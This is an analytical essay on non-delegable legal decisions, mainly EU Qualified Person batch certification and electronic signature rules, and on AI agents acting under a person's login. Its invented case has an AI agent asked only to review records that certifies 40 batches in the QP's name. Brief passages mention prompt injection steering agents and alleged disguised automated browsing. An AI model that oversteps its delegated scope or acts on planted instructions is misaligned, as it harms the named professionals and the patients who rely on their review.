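# Non-delegable legal decisions and AI agents acting under a human's credentials

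## Named signatures, logins and AI agents

A non-delegable act has legal effect only if one particular person performs it. Most legal acts can be delegated. Companies buy and sell through their employees, landlords let flats through agencies, and someone who has signed a power of attorney can sell a house while living abroad. In each case a legal agent, meaning a person or firm with authority to act for another (the principal), performs the act, and it binds the principal. Marriage is an exception in most countries. The couple can leave the catering and most of the paperwork to other people, but there is no marriage unless they each say the vows themselves.

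Several professions depend on acts of roughly this kind. In the European Union, a batch of medicine cannot go on sale until a Qualified Person (QP), who has legally prescribed training, certifies it. An engineer seals the drawings for a bridge, and a doctor signs a prescription. The named person is the one the law requires to make such a decision or sign for it. People disagree about how much of each act that person must do personally, and the disagreement now has practical consequences because AI agents can act under a person's credentials.

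An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions in other systems to reach a goal. It can send an email that a chatbot would only draft. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation (a standards body for online identity), South (2025) contrasts AI agents with ordinary programs, which follow rules written in advance. Clicking a button in an ordinary program is a fairly clear sign of what the user meant to do. An AI agent may have to infer what the user wants, and how far the user's permission goes, from a forwarded email thread or a voice note. If it then acts inside a named person's account, the record can look exactly as if that person had acted.

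### Why the law asks for one name

The law often requires a company's stamp rather than an individual's signature. There are roughly four reasons to require an individual, and an AI agent acting in someone's account affects only some of them.

The plainest reason to require a named person's signature is to identify the signer, so that an inspector knows whom to call if a batch of medicine turns out to be contaminated. A signature also shows intention. It marks the point at which preparation stops and commitment starts, and the formality gives the signer a moment to think again. Where a rule requires a Qualified Person (QP) or a licensed engineer, the signature is also supposed to be evidence that someone with the right training applied it to this batch or this bridge. Last, a named person can be sanctioned. A company can pay a fine and carry on, but an individual who might lose her profession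 has a strong reason to refuse when the production manager is pressing her to release a batch.

If an AI agent acts in her account, her name is still on the record, so the inspector knows whom to call and the authorities have a licence they can revoke. But she may not have intended the action or used her own judgment, and no one can tell from the name whether she did.

### What a person can hand over

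"Delegation" can mean handing over the work, the decision or the responsibility. When a doctor prescribes a drug, a nurse can record the patient's history, software can check for drug interactions, and a secretary can fill in the form. These tasks are the work. The decision is that this patient should take this drug. Responsibility means answering for the outcome, and only part of it can be transferred. The hospital's insurer can pay the damages, but the doctor can't transfer the risk of losing her licence.

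If a legal act is non-delegable, the person entrusted with it must make the decision personally, though anyone can usually do the work leading up to it. Others may perform a non-delegable duty, but whoever holds the duty remains responsible for any failure. In English law, for example, a school may hire an outside firm to teach its pupils to swim. The firm's instructor can lawfully run the lesson, and no teacher needs to be in the water. But if the instructor's carelessness harms a child, the school can be liable as if its own staff had been careless.

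The two ideas are easy to confuse because both are called "non-delegable", but their consequences are very different. If the wrong person speaks the wedding vows, no marriage takes place, whereas the swimming lesson is not void.

### Does the act count, and who answers for it?

Validity is whether an act has its legal effect. Liability is a separate question, because someone can be liable for an act whether or not it is valid. A director who signs a contract without reading it has bound the company, and may be liable to the company for carelessness. If a colleague forges the director's signature, the company normally has no contract, and the forger is liable for the damage. Attribution, the legal step of treating an act as a particular person's, is relevant to both validity and liability but doesn't settle either.

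Existing European law can be applied to ordinary contracts made through AI agents. Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?*, explains that an AI agent has no legal personality, so it cannot be a party to a contract or a defendant. Legally, it is a technical means of expressing somebody's will. Its agreement binds the user only within the authority the user gave it. Beyond that, the user can generally refuse the deal and turn to the tool's provider, unless the user's own conduct gave the seller reason to believe the agent had authority (apparent authority).

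That answer does not apply to non-delegable decisions, because it assumes the person has authority they can give to someone else. Anyone can authorise somebody else to buy a plane ticket. But if certifying a batch is non-delegable, a signed note from a QP saying "certify these in my name" would not authorise anyone to do it.

Rida also describes a ladder of delegation. On the lowest rung, the AI agent prepares everything and a human explicitly approves it. On higher rungs, the agent renews subscriptions within a spending cap, then books, buys and sometimes signs under a mandate that outsiders can verify. At the top, it runs whole chains of transactions. For purchases, the law needs to set limits on the upper rungs and require proof of the mandate. For a non-delegable act, only the lowest rung is available, and much then depends on what the human's approval involved.

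### Credentials, sessions and tokens

A computer system cannot directly detect who is at the keyboard, so it checks credentials. These are whatever it accepts as proof of who is acting, such as a password, a hardware key, an open session or an access token. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two steps that a login screen combines: authentication, which confirms who someone is, and authorization, which determines what they may do. For example, a batch-record system might authenticate a QP at eight in the morning and, because of her role, authorize her account to certify medicines for the rest of the day.

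After a user logs in, a website or program typically starts a session by placing a small piece of data, called a cookie, in the user's browser. The browser sends the cookie back with every later request, and the system treats each request that carries it as coming from the person who logged in. Until the session ends, anyone or anything that controls the browser can do what the account holder can do, without knowing the password.

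An access token is a credential that a service issues to another program so that the program can access an account without holding the password. The account holder sees a list of permissions ("read your calendar", "send email for you") and approves them. The usual standard for this is OAuth.

These pieces give an AI agent three ways to get access. It can work through the person's own login, using her password or a session that she opened. If the system then records only the person, this is usually called impersonation, though the term doesn't necessarily imply fraud, since the person may have arranged this herself. South and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which a physician's AI agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with basic credentials. The portal treats it as a physician and gives it access to every patient record, including a video assessment by a specialist. The AI agent can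 only read text, but the login doesn't indicate this to the portal. The agent makes a diagnosis without the video and adds a stock caveat, which the physician overlooks.

Website owners have their own reasons to object to AI agents using people's logins. Rida recounts that in November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, alleging that its Comet agent had improperly accessed customers' accounts and disguised automated browsing as human activity. Perplexity disputed the claims.

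With a delegated token, an AI agent connects as a separate program that has a person's permission to act. This makes on-behalf-of access possible, in which the system records both the person who delegated and the AI agent that acted. Whether a system records both depends on how it was built. South's white paper recommends replacing impersonation with on-behalf-of access because AI agents now often act indistinguishably from their users, and nobody can tell afterwards who did what.

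The remaining route is to give the AI agent its own account, with its own credentials, permissions and audit trail (the automatic record of who did what in a system, and when). South regards this as necessary where an AI agent acts independently, and notes that the same AI agent may switch between acting independently and acting for a user. This route fails for non-delegable acts because the right to certify or prescribe belongs to the named person's account, and a sensibly run system would not give it to a software account. That is one reason it is tempting to have the AI agent use the person's own login.

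South and colleagues want outsiders to be able to verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific human, and that it has permission for each action. This would nearly solve the problem for travel bookings, but when an act is non-delegable, an accurate record that reads "AI agent, on behalf of the QP" is good evidence that the QP did not make the decision.

### Dots

The first two routes are already ordinary consumer practice. In September 2026 OpenAI launched Dots, personal assistants inside ChatGPT that keep working between conversations, for subscribers paying $100 a month. On December 2 it opened them to the $20 plan. Forlini's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Fortune, 2026) reports that they can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user gives them access to. They are also coming to workplaces. OpenAI's *Bringing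 dots to more people in ChatGPT* says they are on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise, although Ortiz's *Dots opens up* (2026) gives January 13 as the date for that.

Since December 2 a dot can also sign in to websites with the user's saved passwords. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), the dot asks to sign in, and the user checks the address and approves a saved login. The dot then stays signed in until the session expires, so the user doesn't have to approve each visit.

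According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, a password that the user types into the secure sign-in form goes straight to a browser on a remote computer, and the AI model never sees it. This is sensible protection against theft, but it doesn't affect who acts afterwards, because the signed-in session is enough to act in the account without the password. When the form appeared in August, Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* also distinguished the password from the session, which remains on a computer at OpenAI.

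Access through tokens is just as routine. Dots connect to more than 4,000 apps through plugins, according to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch announcement. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* describes app connections for ChatGPT's business customers that use OAuth permissions. OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* explains that where an app needs individual authorisation, the user picks an account and reviews the permissions before approving. Giving agents their own accounts has barely begun by comparison. Ortiz reports that OpenAI plans to give dots their own email address, to which users can forward messages.

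OpenAI requires users to take over for the most sensitive actions, such as changing a password or transferring money, and designed the cloud browser to ask for confirmation before doing anything that is hard to reverse or that creates a financial or legal commitment. These product rules are based on how much is at stake, so they may not cover every action that the law requires a particular person to take. In a company's internal software, for example, the button that certifies a batch may look much like the button that saves a comment. OpenAI also warns that hidden instructions in a web page or email can steer a dot into unwanted actions, and that its defences reduce this risk without eliminating it. An action taken in a user's session could therefore follow a stranger's instructions.

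### Forty batches in twelve minutes

In an invented case, a QP at a medicines factory logs in to the system that holds the batch records, in which operators document each step of manufacture. Forty batches are waiting. She asks an AI agent, working in her open session, to review the records and list anything out of order. The agent produces the list, but the session also gives it her right to certify, and it goes on to certify all 40 batches in 12 minutes, or 18 seconds a batch. One of them has an unresolved deviation, meaning that something in its manufacture departed from the approved procedure and nobody has yet established whether it matters. The audit trail shows 40 certifications under her name, although she has not opened any of the files.

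If certification requires the QP's own decision, none of the 40 batches is certified, including the 39 without deviations, and any that have left the factory were never legally released. Who is responsible matters most for the batch with the deviation. The QP who left her session open to the AI agent, the firm that let her do so, and the developer whose product treated a request for a review as permission to certify could each be held responsible.

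There are five views of what has happened here.

1. Only the named person can decide or sign, so the 40 certifications have no effect, whatever the audit trail contains.
2. Whatever happens under a login is the account holder's act, so she has certified 40 batches and cannot disown one of them.
3. A licensed professional may hand the work to any person or tool, provided that she directs it closely enough, and her signature then means that she answers for the result.
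4. The firm that put the AI agent to work, or the developer that built it, should answer, because the named person had little control over how it behaved.
5. The law can authorise a system to take the named person's place, and where it has done so nobody needs to show that a human decided.

Some of these views are compatible. An inspector could hold both that the certifications are void and that the firm should pay for the recall. But the certifications cannot be both void and binding as the QP's own act, and the factory has to know which they are before it ships the 39 sound batches.

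## Only the named person may decide: the EU Qualified Person

EU medicines law is the best support for the strictest view, because only a Qualified Person (QP) can certify a batch. But the same rules let the QP delegate almost all of the checks beforehand, so how well the law supports that view depends largely on what the QP must still do.

### Who may be a QP

Directive 2001/83/EC, the EU's main law on medicines for people, sets the qualifications. A QP normally needs a university course of at least four years in pharmacy, medicine, chemistry, biology or a closely related subject, and at least two years of practical experience in testing medicines at a licensed manufacturer. A longer degree reduces the experience required. Every manufacturer must have at least one QP permanently at its disposal, so a firm that loses its only QP can't release anything until it finds another.

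The Directive also lets EU countries suspend a QP temporarily as soon as they open disciplinary or administrative proceedings for a failure of duty, before anyone has proved the failure. This puts the QP's career at immediate risk. An AI agent has no career to lose, and if it performs badly, the firm can replace it the same day and carry on.

A new Directive will soon replace this one, as part of an EU reform package that enters into force on 23 December 2026, according to *EU’s new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026) from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Member states must then write the Directive into national law, as Taylor Wessing's *The 2026 pharma package* (2026) explains, so little will change for manufacturers this winter. The reported change for QPs concerns their qualifications, and nothing in it would let software qualify. *GMP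 Update*, an account of the Commission's original proposal, describes the qualification conditions moving from the main text to an annex, and *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation* found no "real relief" in the new version.

### From checking to sale

The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), part of the EU guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), the quality rules for making medicines, sets out the detailed rules for release. Release has three steps. First, the manufacturer follows set procedures to check how it made and tested the batch. A QP then certifies that the batch complies with GMP and with its marketing authorisation, the licence that fixes how the product must be made and tested. The factory moves the batch to saleable stock or exports it only after certification. An uncertified batch stays at the factory or travels under quarantine to another approved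 site, and the firm needs safeguards, such as separate storage or a validated computer system, to stop anyone from selling it early.

Only a QP can take the middle step, certification, and it must be a QP of the manufacturer or importer described in the marketing authorisation. Where several factories work on one batch, their QPs can share responsibility only with each other, under a formal written agreement that should also specify who assesses any deviations. The batch certificate is written in the first person ("I hereby certify..."), above the QP's name, signature and date.

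Few professional duties are as strictly personal as the QP's duty to certify. A batch can't be released until the QP has certified it, even if nothing is wrong with the tablets.

The company that holds the marketing authorisation has ultimate responsibility for the medicine's safety, quality and efficacy over its lifetime. The QP has the narrower responsibility of ensuring that each batch has been made and checked as the law and the licence require.

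### Three duties to keep and 21 to hand over

Paragraph 1.6 of Annex 16 lists only three things that the QP "must personally ensure", all more administrative than pharmaceutical: that the manufacturer's licence permits the certification, that the firm has met any extra national requirements, and that the certification goes into a register.

Paragraph 1.7 lists 21 points, including whether the batch records are complete, whether the test results meet the specification, whether the manufacturing process is still in its validated state, and whether investigations have gone far enough to support certification. The QP is responsible for making sure that all 21 are in order, but may delegate the tasks to "appropriately trained personnel or third parties".

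So supporters of the strict view can't claim that EU law requires the QP to do the checking personally. Nobody could do it alone in a modern supply chain, since the 21 points include audits of every site that made the active substance, and imported medicines may have passed through several countries before they reach the QP.

That leaves the QP to judge whether other people's work adds up to a compliant batch. She needs "detailed knowledge of the steps for which they are taking responsibility", and she should know about any deviation that could affect compliance and take it into account. She may still certify a batch with a deviation if the product meets its registered specifications, someone has investigated the deviation thoroughly and corrected the cause, and a risk assessment concludes that the effect on quality, safety or efficacy is negligible. People can disagree about what counts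 as "thoroughly" or "negligible", and on the strict view the law leaves these judgments to a trained and accountable person rather than to a fixed threshold.

### Can software be "appropriately trained personnel"?

Annex 16 is more than a decade old, and its drafters were presumably thinking of laboratory staff and contract auditors. Read literally, paragraph 1.7 doesn't cover software. "Personnel" are people, and the training the drafters had in mind is hardly the kind AI models go through. "Third parties" are outside organisations. The section on relying on them concerns audits and outsourced work, which the manufacturer has to define and agree with the other side. An AI agent can't be a party to an agreement, as Rida pointed out for ordinary contracts.

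A more generous reading leads to much the same practical result. Factories already use computers for many of the 21 tasks. When laboratory software compares a test result with the specification, people regard the analyst who runs it as the QP's delegate, not the software. The same idea appears in PIC/S's *Annex 11*, a draft revision of the GMP rules on computer systems. PIC/S, the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme, is a network of medicines inspectorates that writes GMP rules together with the EU. The draft's glossary defines a computerised system as a function integrated with a computer and "performed by trained personnel". On this reading, an AI agent may read batch records as long as a trained person, possibly the QP herself, uses it and answers to the QP for the result.

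The next condition in paragraph 1.7 is harder. The QP will have to rely on the firm's quality system, and should have "on-going assurance that this reliance is well founded". Annex 16 doesn't define this phrase, but the rules for relying on other people's audits are a reasonable guide. The audit report must describe in detail what the auditors looked at, and it must receive a written final assessment and approval. The QP should have access to the supporting documents and, before certifying a batch, should know the result of any audit with a critical impact on quality. The firm must also repeat the audit at intervals that depend on the risk.

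For an AI agent that reviews batch records, the equivalent would be a precise description of what it checks, measurements of how often it misses something, approval by a person who has examined those measurements, and new measurements at intervals. A successful demonstration on the day of purchase would not be enough. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, points out that a vendor hosting the model can also change it, its hidden instructions or its safety filters on the vendor's own schedule. The factory's evidence then applies to a system that no longer exists, and the factory may not notice.

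In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari gives an example of reliance that was not well founded. A European drug company had built an AI tool that read descriptions of deviations and proposed a risk class for each. The quality team approved every classification, each of which looked reasonable. Months later, a periodic review compared the sites and found that one had never had a deviation classified as high-risk. The tool had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. The tool didn't find words such as "sterile" in the site's descriptions, so it scored every deviation as medium or low, including some that should have been high.

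This is only one consultant's anecdote, but it closely resembles the QP's situation. A QP who saw those classifications one batch at a time would have had no reason to doubt them. Assurance had to come from someone who looked at several hundred together, and from a rule against using the tool at a site whose data it hadn't been trained on. The company introduced such a rule afterwards.

### Personal accounts and a fresh login

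Under the version of Annex 11 in force since 2011, a computer system that records batch certification should let only QPs certify and should identify which QP did so. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) allows a QP to certify from outside the factory under certain conditions, including that only the QP may edit the certification function.

But these controls restrict accounts, so they would not stop an AI agent in a QP's open session from editing the certification function.

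The 2025 draft of Annex 11 is stricter: every user should have a unique, personal account, and sharing one violates data integrity unless it is read-only. A smart card or token is not enough on its own if another user could use it. Users must keep their passwords confidential from all other users. The system should log users out after a period of inactivity, although an AI agent that keeps clicking would presumably prevent the logout.

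The draft's most important change for AI agents is in clause 13.3, which requires users to authenticate again in full when they sign electronically, at least as securely as at login. For further signatures made immediately afterwards, a password or fingerprint is enough. Relying on the earlier login is "not acceptable".

This rule would have stopped the AI agent in the 40-batch example at the first batch. The agent had the QP's open session, but the system would have required her full login for the first signature and at least her password or fingerprint for each of the other 39. The protection is weaker if the agent can also use a saved password, as OpenAI's dots now can on websites where the user approves the login. A fingerprint reader would be harder to get past.

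PIC/S and the EU seem not to have considered AI agents when they wrote the draft. It requires the audit trail to log "all manual user interactions", but it is unclear whether an AI agent's clicks are "manual". The draft also bans letting other users have a password, without indicating whether an AI agent is another user or part of the QP's own equipment.

### The draft ban on generative AI

The EU and PIC/S consulted at the same time, from July to October 2025, on a companion document, *Annex 22*, which would be the first GMP annex devoted to artificial intelligence. It covers AI models in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Such a model must be static, so it doesn't keep learning while in use, and deterministic, so the same input always produces the same output. Generative AI and large language models "should not be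 used in critical GMP applications". Firms may use them in other work if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that the output is suitable.

Drapeau notes that the word "agent" appears nowhere in the draft's six pages, but the ban still applies to an AI agent built on a large language model because of that model.

The ban goes further than Annex 16, which reserves the decision for the QP but lets her share out the work. Draft Annex 22 would also bar a language model from doing the critical part of that work. A review that determines which deviations the QP hears about seems to have a direct impact on product quality. If so, the QP in the example broke the draft rule when she asked for the list, before the AI agent certified anything. A firm could argue that the review is non-critical because a human reads every record afterwards, but then the AI agent saves the QP very little time.

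For the models it allows, the draft lets firms do less testing if they rely more on a human operator. Suppose a factory uses an image model to help an inspector spot cracked vials. If the factory tests the model less and relies more on her, then under clause 3.3 the description of the model's intended use must include her responsibility, and the firm should monitor her training and the consistency of her performance "like any other manual process". Clause 10.5 adds that the firm should keep records of her work. She may have to review or test every output, depending on how critical the process is and how much testing the model has had.

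Bhandari, in Pharmaceutical Online, reads these clauses as letting firms trade model testing for monitored human review, and considers the review harder, since most teams have far more practice testing software than showing that a person reviews consistently. Clause 4.3 also requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the firm must know how often its own people make mistakes. According to Drapeau, most organisations have never measured this.

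The exchange only partly supports the strict view. A human makes the decision, as that view requires, but the clauses refer to "a human operator", who need not be a QP. They also treat the operator's judgment as something that may be unreliable and require the firm to measure it, so a well-qualified person's signature isn't enough by itself.

### What industry wants and what regulators have answered

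The consultation drew about 1,300 comments on Annex 22. According to EMA's (2026) notes of a February meeting, industry associations asked for a more flexible approach to AI in manufacturing, potentially including generative AI in critical uses "if supported by a robust risk-based framework". They also wanted templates, checklists and worked examples. The regulators replied that they were still in "listening mode" and had no position yet. They warned the associations not to expect very detailed rules, because so much depends on context and companies remain responsible for complying.

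The best argument against the ban is that it sorts models by how they work instead of by what could go wrong. Drapeau compares language models with people, who also give different answers to the same question on different days. Drug makers have dealt with this by training and qualifying their staff, monitoring their performance, and assigning the important decisions to a named person, not by trying to make staff deterministic. On this argument, a firm should test the combination of a particular person, a particular version of a system, and one defined task, and test again if any of the three changes.

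Drapeau acknowledges that this would not be easy. Several of the draft's controls assume things that a language model may not provide. For example, the firm has to show that its test cases were not in the model's training data, which is impossible if the vendor won't disclose the data. The firm should also set a confidence threshold below which the model may answer "undecided", but a language model can state something false fluently and with high confidence. A reviewer therefore has to catch errors that the system doesn't flag. These are good reasons for caution about language models in particular, and they would still apply if the outputs were perfectly repeatable.

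Regulators have moved some way towards the industry's position. In *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*, O'Connell (2026) interviewed the EMA's Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the inspectors' working group behind the draft. Cuddy said the drafters had to decide whether the text could focus less on the type of model and more on its impact on quality and patients, and how far firms could reduce the risks. The EMA then held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. Its event page, *Good manufacturing practice*, lists questions for the experts, including how much human oversight is still necessary once a firm has installed technical guardrails, and whether there are "classes of critical decisions where no combination of guardrails and oversight would be sufficient".

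A supporter of the strict view would answer yes to the last question and give batch certification as the first example. It isn't clear that anyone at the workshop did so. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) listed speakers from industry and professional associations to lead all six topics and allotted 55 minutes to human oversight and accountability. The second day was a closed meeting of the drafting group. The EMA expected a report to follow, and in August Drapeau could still say nothing more about the outcome. The inspectors planned to give the Commission a final text in the last quarter of 2026. Annex 22 was still a draft on 4 November, when Pharmaceutical Online published Bhandari's article.

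A much softer Annex 22 would not change the QP's position. The consultation covered Annex 11, Annex 22 and a chapter on documentation, but did not reopen Annex 16. Regulators may well allow a language model to read batch records in critical work, but even then only a QP could certify the batch.

### The American quality unit and Purolea

The United States protects patients from bad batches without a QP. Its Food and Drug Administration (FDA) places the duty on the manufacturer's quality control unit, which the rules define as any person or part of the organisation that the firm designates. The unit reviews batch records before release, and approves or rejects procedures and specifications. Its staff need suitable education, training and experience, but no individual has a personal legal status like the QP's, and the firm can change who signs from one day to the next. (21 CFR Part 11 governs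 how they sign electronically.)

The FDA has already warned a firm that left much of this work to AI. Inspectors visited Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic products in Livonia, Michigan, in October 2025. FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter dated April 2, describes insects, filth and leaves in several areas of the facility, and a loading door that opened the manufacturing area to the outdoors. The firm had released products without testing them for microbes and had not properly tested its ingredients, including some at risk of a type of contamination that has killed people elsewhere. Two of the products, for shingles and genital herpes, were unapproved new drugs.

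The owner told the inspectors that she had used AI agents to help the firm comply with FDA rules. The agents had written the specifications, procedures and master production records, which set out how to make each product. Nobody had adequately reviewed these documents. When the inspectors told her that she should have validated her manufacturing process before distributing any drugs, she replied that she hadn't known about the requirement, because the AI agent had never told her.

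The FDA did not accept this as an excuse. It treated the failure to review the AI-written documents as a violation of the quality unit's duty to approve procedures and specifications. It also found that the unit had not ensured that anyone reviewed batch records before release. The firm had stopped making drugs by then, but if it starts again and uses AI for this kind of work, the FDA requires that "an authorized human representative" of its quality unit review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent.

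The FDA's letter is a warning, not a court judgment, and the factory would have been in trouble even without AI, because it had insects in it and did no microbial testing. As far as the letter shows, the AI agents didn't write documents under anyone else's name, so this isn't a case of impersonation. But the FDA's remedy is a rule about who decides. The AI agent can draft, and a human with authority has to clear what it drafts, which is the lowest rung of Rida's ladder.

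The letter also shows that the strict view can apply without a QP. The FDA asks for a human, but any authorised member of the quality unit will do. American law also imposes consequences on the product as well as the firm. Because Purolea's methods and controls fell short, its drugs were legally "adulterated", whether or not anything was wrong with a particular bottle. Like an EU firm that skips the QP, an American firm that skips the human review may therefore have a good product that it can't lawfully sell.

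### The 40 batches under the strict view

On this view, the register at the invented factory has 40 entries but no certifications. Annex 16 doesn't state the legal effect of an entry made by someone other than the QP, and it is guidance on interpreting GMP, so the argument must rest on how the rules fit together. A factory may release a batch only after a QP has certified it, and certifying a batch means stating that it complies. The QP made no such statement about any of the 40 batches, because she asked only for a list of problems.

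An express instruction to certify wouldn't have helped either, since she can share that power only with other QPs.

For sound batches that are still in the warehouse, this is little more than a nuisance. The Qualified Person goes through the review, satisfies herself that she can rely on it, and certifies the batches under the new date. The firm corrects the 40 false entries, because inspectors must be able to consult the register for at least five years.

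The strongest objection to this view probably concerns sound batches that have already shipped without a lawful release. A recall would be expensive, and it might leave patients without a drug they need because a decision was missing. But the example only stipulates that 39 batches are sound. At a real factory, nobody with the QP's training and duties would know that yet. An inspector who heard about the 12 minutes would see 40 batches of unknown quality, with no assurance except the output of a system that had just misread a request for a review. The authorities might still decide that leaving the medicine on the market is safer for patients than recalling it, but that decision wouldn't turn the entries into certifications.

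Even the QP herself could not properly have certified the batch with the unresolved deviation, because nobody had established that the deviation's effect was negligible.

The absence of a certification does not protect her either. She let software work in a session with her certification rights, and the register now contains false entries in her name. A national authority could open proceedings and suspend her while it decides whether she failed in her duties. The firm would also have to explain why its system accepted 40 signatures without a fresh login.

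If she had read the AI agent's list, set aside the batch with the deviation, and certified the other 39 herself in the same 12 minutes without opening a file, she would have made the decisions. Annex 16 allows her to rely on work she hasn't done. Whether she was right to rely on it would depend on the assurance she had about the AI agent and whether she knew enough about each batch. But Annex 16 sets no minimum time for a certification and doesn't expressly require her to open the batch record.

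## Only the named person may sign: electronic signature rules

Many rules on electronic signatures require the named person to do the signing, even if she has already made the decision herself. These rules cover lawyers, doctors and laboratory managers as well as QPs. If the QP had read all 40 batch records, decided that 39 batches complied, and told the AI agent to certify those 39 in her name, she would have made the decisions herself but would not have met this requirement.

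### Simple, advanced and qualified signatures

The EU's 2014 eIDAS Regulation recognises three grades of electronic signature. The definitions appear in Osborne Clarke's *eIDAS-Regulation and Digital Omnibus* (2025), a law firm's copy of the Regulation showing the European Commission's proposed changes. A simple electronic signature is data that the signatory uses to sign and that is "attached to or logically associated with other data". A name typed at the end of an email can qualify.

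An advanced signature must also be uniquely linked to the signatory, identify her, and make any later change to the document detectable. Under Article 26, she must create it with data that she can use, "with a high level of confidence", under her sole control.

A qualified electronic signature is an advanced electronic signature that the signer makes with a certified device and a certificate from a government-supervised provider. It automatically has the legal effect of a handwritten signature. A court can't reject lower grades of signature just because they are electronic, but anyone who relies on one may have to prove who made it.

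The "data" under her control is usually a private key, a long secret number. The signing device reduces the document to a short fingerprint and combines it with the key to produce the signature. The certificate contains her name and a public number that matches the key, which lets anyone check that this exact document was signed with her key. If somebody changes even a comma afterwards, the check fails. But a successful check shows only that the key was used, not whether she, her assistant or an AI agent used the device.

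The rules define a signatory as "a natural person who creates an electronic signature", which excludes companies and AI agents. An employee's certificate may mention her employer, but the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1943* (2025) requires it to identify the employee as its subject.

### Sole control of a key in a distant data centre

Signatories used to keep the signing key on a smart card. In remote signing, the key stays in secure hardware run by a provider. The signatory approves each use, for example with a PIN and a phone app, and the provider's machine then applies the key. Under European Commission rules, a certificate issuer that manages this hardware for its customer must be a qualified provider of that service.

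Sole control therefore requires that the key work only when she wants it to, even if she doesn't hold it and it is in another country. An AI agent could prepare a contract, send it to the signing service and wait for her to enter her PIN, and she would still have sole control. If the agent also has the PIN and can read the codes on her phone, it can sign at any time without her.

EU member states must also offer people a digital identity wallet, an app that can make qualified signatures. People may soon be able to sign with the legal force of a handwritten signature by tapping a few times on an ordinary phone, so it will matter a great deal which other software on the phone can operate the wallet.

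### A company can seal but not sign

eIDAS provides the electronic seal for documents that come from a firm rather than a person. It uses much the same technology as a signature, but the certificate names a legal person, such as a company. A seal shows where a document came from and that nobody has changed it since. The firm must have the sealing key under its control, but the Regulation does not require "sole" control, as it does for signatures. Companies act through whichever people and machines they choose, so a server can seal ten thousand invoices overnight without any employee looking at them.

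A firm could honestly let an AI agent issue documents under the firm's seal, because a seal implies nothing about a particular person. But eIDAS doesn't change other laws' requirements about form. If a rule requires a named person's signature, the firm can add its seal but can't substitute it for the signature. A medicines manufacturer could seal a batch certificate to protect it against tampering, but the certificate would still need the QP's signature.

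### "Genuine owners" under 21 CFR Part 11

American drug makers sign electronic records under 21 CFR Part 11, which has set the FDA's conditions for trusting electronic signatures since 1997. Each signature must be "unique to one individual", and the firm must verify that person's identity before issuing it. A signed record must show the signer's name, the time of signing, and what the signature means, such as review or approval.

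An electronic signature that doesn't use a fingerprint or other biometric needs at least two components, typically a user name and a password. Only their "genuine owners" may use them. When someone signs several records in one continuous session, she must use all the components for the first and, for each later one, at least one component that only she can use. If she leaves and comes back, she must use all of them again.

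Firms must also set up their systems so that using someone else's signature takes "collaboration of two or more individuals". The drafters wanted to stop a dishonest colleague from forging an approval alone. But a firm loses this protection if it leaves a saved password where an AI agent can use it, because the agent can then forge an approval without an accomplice.

Finally, Part 11 requires written policies that hold people "accountable and responsible for actions initiated under their electronic signatures". Being held responsible for a forged signature doesn't make it genuine. A laboratory manager who lends out her password may have to answer for an approval she didn't give.

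### Signing for a controlled drug

The strictest of these rules, the US Drug Enforcement Administration's (DEA) 21 CFR Part 1311, covers electronic prescriptions for controlled drugs such as opioids. To sign one, a doctor needs two of three factors: something she knows, such as a password; something she has, such as a hardware token separate from the computer; and something she is, such as a fingerprint.

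The practitioner authenticates when she signs a prescription, even if she has already logged in. The screen shows the prescription and a notice that completing the authentication legally signs it, and that only the practitioner named there may do so. Because the authentication is the signature, there is no separate "sign" button for an AI agent to press in a session she has left open.

The doctor must keep sole possession of the token. She may not share her password or let any other person use her credentials to sign, and she has one business day to report a lost or compromised token. If she fails to keep her credentials secure, the DEA may suspend or revoke the registration that lets her prescribe these drugs.

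Staff can prepare nearly everything except the signature. A nurse may enter the patient, the drug, the dose and the quantity, as long as the doctor signs. The regulation calls the nurse an "agent" in the legal sense, meaning someone who acts on the doctor's behalf. There seems to be no reason software couldn't fill in the same fields, since prescribing programs already complete many of them.

The doctor can use one authentication for several prescriptions only if they are all for the same patient and she has marked each one as ready to sign, so 40 patients require at least 40 authentications. The software must also give her a monthly log of the controlled drugs prescribed in her name, which should help her spot any she didn't sign for.

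### What the patent office wrote about AI

None of these texts mentions an AI system that signs for someone. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) addressed the question in its April 2024 *Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Tools in Practice*. Lawyers may use AI to draft applications, fill in forms and upload documents, and they have no general duty to disclose it. But nearly every document needs a person's signature, and "the signer of the document cannot delegate this act to another person or entity". An AI tool may not sign in its own name or enter a person's signature for them.

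Before this technology existed, the office's patent manual forbade a secretary to type a lawyer's signature, even on the lawyer's instructions. The guidance applies the same rule to software.

The office also does not allow AI tools to have accounts. Only natural persons can open one, because each user must individually agree to the terms of use. A lawyer can sponsor accounts for her support staff, but the guidance expressly rules out sponsoring an AI tool. She may still use an AI tool to help her file, as long as she makes sure it doesn't go beyond what she is authorised to see and submit.

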